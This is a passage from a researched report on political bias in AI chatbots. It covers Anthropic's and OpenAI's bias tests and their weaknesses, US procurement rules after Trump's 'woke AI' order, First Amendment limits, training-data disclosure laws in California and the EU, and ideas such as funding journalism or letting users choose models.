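Anthropic does use the words "equal depth", but it applies them to "opposing political viewpoints". It also wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". A model that followed those aims would not treat anti-vaccine claims as equal to vaccine science. The press release gives no example of Claude treating them as equal.

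The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's test than to its stated aims. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair taking opposite sides of a US political topic. The pairs covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay, telling a joke or assessing evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether one answer was better or both were similarly helpful, and a pair counted as even-handed if the model gave "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%. The model also checked each answer for counterarguments and refusals.

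| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given | Not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes how the test's grader considers evidence and persuasiveness when a model argues a case, and accuracy and clarity when it explains something. Some requests are for research that supports a position. If asked for research showing that vaccines cause autism, an honest model would answer that no good research shows this. If asked for research showing that they don't, it could cite large studies. The grader might prefer the second answer, which would lower the model's score even though both answers were accurate.

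The test gives developers a small incentive towards false balance. Anthropic's examples of its topics include education policy, police reform and abortion, which are largely disputes about values. Each topic makes up 0.67% of the test, so even five topics with one-sided evidence could lower an honest model's score by no more than about 3 percentage points. Leaving out such topics or scoring them for accuracy alone would remove this incentive.

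The rankings have other weaknesses. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. It also used its own model as the main judge. GPT-5 agreed with that judge on 92% of even-handedness decisions, but Anthropic's reported Cohen's kappa of 0.55 implies that chance would have produced about 82% agreement, because most pairs were even-handed. The two judges differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was vague or much less persuasive.

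A model can also score high and still have a political lean. In most of the test, the user picks a side and the model argues it, so the score gives little information about which way the model leans on an open question. That may be why a later Claude model still leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to ordinary questions. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic that run from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

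- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- repeating and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user did not ask for only one
- refusing a political question without good reason

The first and fourth definitions allow for accuracy, since a model may correct a user's facts and need not invent a second side where no legitimate one exists. But the grader must make the hardest decision, which is what counts as legitimate.

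OpenAI reports that its models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be low even if political answers were often slanted. If 1% of answers were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased. OpenAI excluded answers that depend on web search, which are most exposed to differences in publishers' crawler rules.

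Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can apply. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. But once prompts are published, a developer can train a model on them and raise its score without making it fairer in general.

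Hall would rather rely on users' judgements, but told Harrison that surveys as large as the one by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are too expensive to run regularly. Hall also warns that a neutral tone can introduce its own slant by reinforcing the status quo.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Trump's order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, though it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the visibility condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications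 or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is a set of paired political prompts, the kind of method that the February report's sponsors criticised Anthropic for using.

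Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation matters because vendors can choose tests on which they do well, and rankings vary widely between tests.

The wording became milder as officials turned it into contract terms. OMB's version of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI". The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, softened the wording further after companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir criticised its drafts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Its final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build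 a model that answers factually.

But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. A vendor therefore has fewer written rules to follow but less protection against an official who dislikes the model's answers.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a policy that GSA can use immediately. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials template contract language the next day and told them that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. The Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own mandatory policy in May. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends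 it.

### The fear of a tilt to the right

The Washington Post reported that the order "triggered fears from Democrats that AI could start tilting to the right". Those fears stem partly from who wrote it. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by WCCB Charlotte, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said he told colleagues who asked how to define "woke" that "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo", a conservative activist.

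The other reason is money. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues in the statement *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"* that companies with large federal contracts will avoid any answer that might upset the administration. A company doesn't have to change its public chatbot to sell to the government, because OMB's guidance mentions customer-specific instructions that agencies can add to a model. But it is simpler to keep a model's political behaviour the same for every customer, so a contract term could still influence what the public sees.

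There is little sign of this so far. In late 2025, before OMB issued its guidance, Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, the mainstream ones had not moved right. The Post ran its test three months after the agencies' March 2026 deadline and still found a left lean in most models.

Grok shows that an owner's preferences can change a model faster than a procurement rule can. In July 2025, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix, and the next day's version gave low birth rates instead. Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal" on one of Brookings' two quizzes, though it moved right on the other.

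The argument continued into December 2026. Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) criticises Vice President JD Vance for warning that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers, while possibly exempting Musk.

### What the First Amendment allows

At a March 2025 conference described by the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh said that the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to control speech, probably rules out any law requiring AI models to be politically neutral. Most participants also doubted that a government decree could work, because officials would have to decide what neutrality means and who checks the answers.

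The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency can refuse a chatbot that gives its staff slanted summaries, just as it can refuse one that is slow. Markey objects on constitutional grounds that the order uses purchasing to change what companies say to everyone else. That objection weakens as contract terms become narrower and more clearly limited to the government's own use.

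Officials can also put pressure on AI companies without buying their products. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, challenged AI companies over how their chatbots ranked Trump. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change those answers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls such threats "jawboning", which is often but not always illegal. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about chatbot answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Such a policy would cover even chatbots that the government does not buy.

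The same limits apply to laws that would enforce accuracy. Volokh expects the First Amendment to protect most false statements by AI models unless they are libellous. Congress would therefore struggle to ban a chatbot from repeating a conspiracy site's claims about an election, even if researchers proved that the claims came from the chatbot's training data. Courts are usually more likely to uphold laws that require companies to publish facts about their products.

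### What developers disclose

Both camps object to secrecy, but at different stages of a model's development. The America First Policy Institute wants users to be able to see the choices that shape a chatbot's answers. The executive order partly meets that demand by accepting system prompts and test results as evidence. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good want a breakdown of the training data, which neither the order nor OMB's guidance specifically requires.

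The sponsors say that transparency about training data "has sharply declined since 2020", which is accurate for the leading commercial developers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources and the weight of each in training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 names only broad categories, such as public internet text, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

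Meta made a similar change within five months. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model gave percentages for seven sources, but the Llama 2 paper in July mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The decline in disclosure was therefore more an abrupt drop around 2023 than a steady slide from 2020.

A return to the disclosure standards of 2020 would not settle the argument either. GPT-3's training data table lists filtered Common Crawl text as a single source, so a reader can't tell how much came from the New York Times or Breitbart. The Allen Institute for AI has disclosed far more about Olmo 3 than OpenAI did about GPT-3, which is why Ceron and colleagues could count the political documents in Olmo 3's training data. GSA's clause defines a model as "fully open" if its code, parameters and datasets are all available for inspection. The clause exempts these models from some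 rules on foreign control, but that gives companies little incentive to disclose a trade secret.

California and the European Union now require some disclosure from closed developers as well. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data are licensed or contain copyrighted or personal material. Musk's xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

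The California summaries are unlikely to reveal political or factual skew. Developers must describe their datasets but do not have to list websites or say how much text each one supplied, so a phrase such as "publicly available web pages" can cover thousands of newspapers and conspiracy sites.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. They must name their crawlers and the main public datasets they used, give the collection period, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that don't comply. Companies have until August 2027 to meet the requirements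 for models released before August 2025.

A researcher could match the EU lists with MBFC's or NewsGuard's ratings and see which outlets a company had scraped. Large news sites should appear, because they publish far more text than the average domain. But the template does not require companies to report how much text came from each site, so two companies could publish identical lists even if one had ten times as much text from reputable newspapers as the other. The list also covers only a company's own scraping, so it need not break down a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl. It shows what the company gathered before filtering.

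Testing the February claim directly would require the number of tokens from each news outlet that remained after filtering. Developers could publish those counts without releasing any articles, but the counts would help publishers sue them for copyright infringement and help propagandists choose which sites to imitate. A developer could reduce both risks by giving the counts to an independent auditor, who would publish totals for each group of outlets.

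Several critics favour outside checks. Rozado wants independent platforms to monitor chatbots for political bias, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) recommends regular external audits. Outsiders can already audit a chatbot's answers without the developer's help, but only an audit of the training data could show whether blocking had contributed to a slant.

### Paying for better sources

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good call on Congress, the states and regulators to act. They say their report ends with recommendations, but the press release does not list them. González, of Free Press, writes in Pressing Issues that the suggestions concern transparency and access to credible information.

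González would go further and put more money into public and ethnic media, community newsrooms and other trusted local sources. González sees accurate information as a public good, like a library or a park, and argues that the commercial model no longer funds enough of it. González also proposes privacy laws and more media literacy teaching, and thinks AI companies should pay for research into AI's risks.

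Public funding could also make more journalism available as training data, an effect González does not discuss. Newspapers block crawlers mainly to protect what they sell, so an outlet with secure public funding would have less reason to block them. Requiring funded journalism to be open to everyone, including crawlers, would make access more certain. Such funding would be expensive and would also raise political problems. Somebody has to decide which outlets deserve support, and a government can withdraw it, as the Trump administration has tried to do with the US public broadcasters PBS and NPR. New reporting would also take years to become a noticeable share of a training dataset.

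Paid access for crawlers would leave publishers in control. A site could block any crawler whose operator did not pay a small fee for each page, which would suit newspapers too small to negotiate licensing deals. At one cent a page, ten million articles would cost $100,000. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but many university groups could not, and Common Crawl would need the publishers' permission to give away articles it had bought.

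Fees could also worsen the skew. If reputable newspapers charge and partisan sites remain free, a developer on a tight budget has a reason to train on the free text. Paid access would correct the imbalance only if developers valued reliable reporting enough to pay for it.

### Letting users choose

Several participants at the Hoover conference expected a market in models with different political values. Companies could measure each model's slant, publish the result and let users pick. Hall told Harrison that this "lowers the stakes", because no single company would dictate values to everyone. Such a market also avoids most constitutional problems, since the government would not have to define neutrality.

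The obvious risk is that people may choose a chatbot that confirms what they already believe. Quality may also suffer. Brookings found that Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but it changed its answers between attempts on 42.5% of them and garbled phrases as simple as "strongly agree".

Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's Truth Social network, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet scored left of centre on both of Brookings' quizzes. It runs on technology from Perplexity and seems to have had little political tuning of its own. Changing a chatbot's sources may therefore not be enough to make it conservative, and the same probably applies to making it more liberal or more accurate.

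Choice also does little for the many people who see AI answers at the top of a search page, where the search company has already picked the model. Brookings suggests that developers recruit raters from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds, which would affect those default answers too. Alice Siu of Stanford and Bailey Flanigan of MIT presented a related idea at the Hoover conference, in which groups of users, rather than executives, make a platform's most contentious decisions. Both approaches would take some of the decisions away from a few companies, though people would still disagree about what counts as fair.
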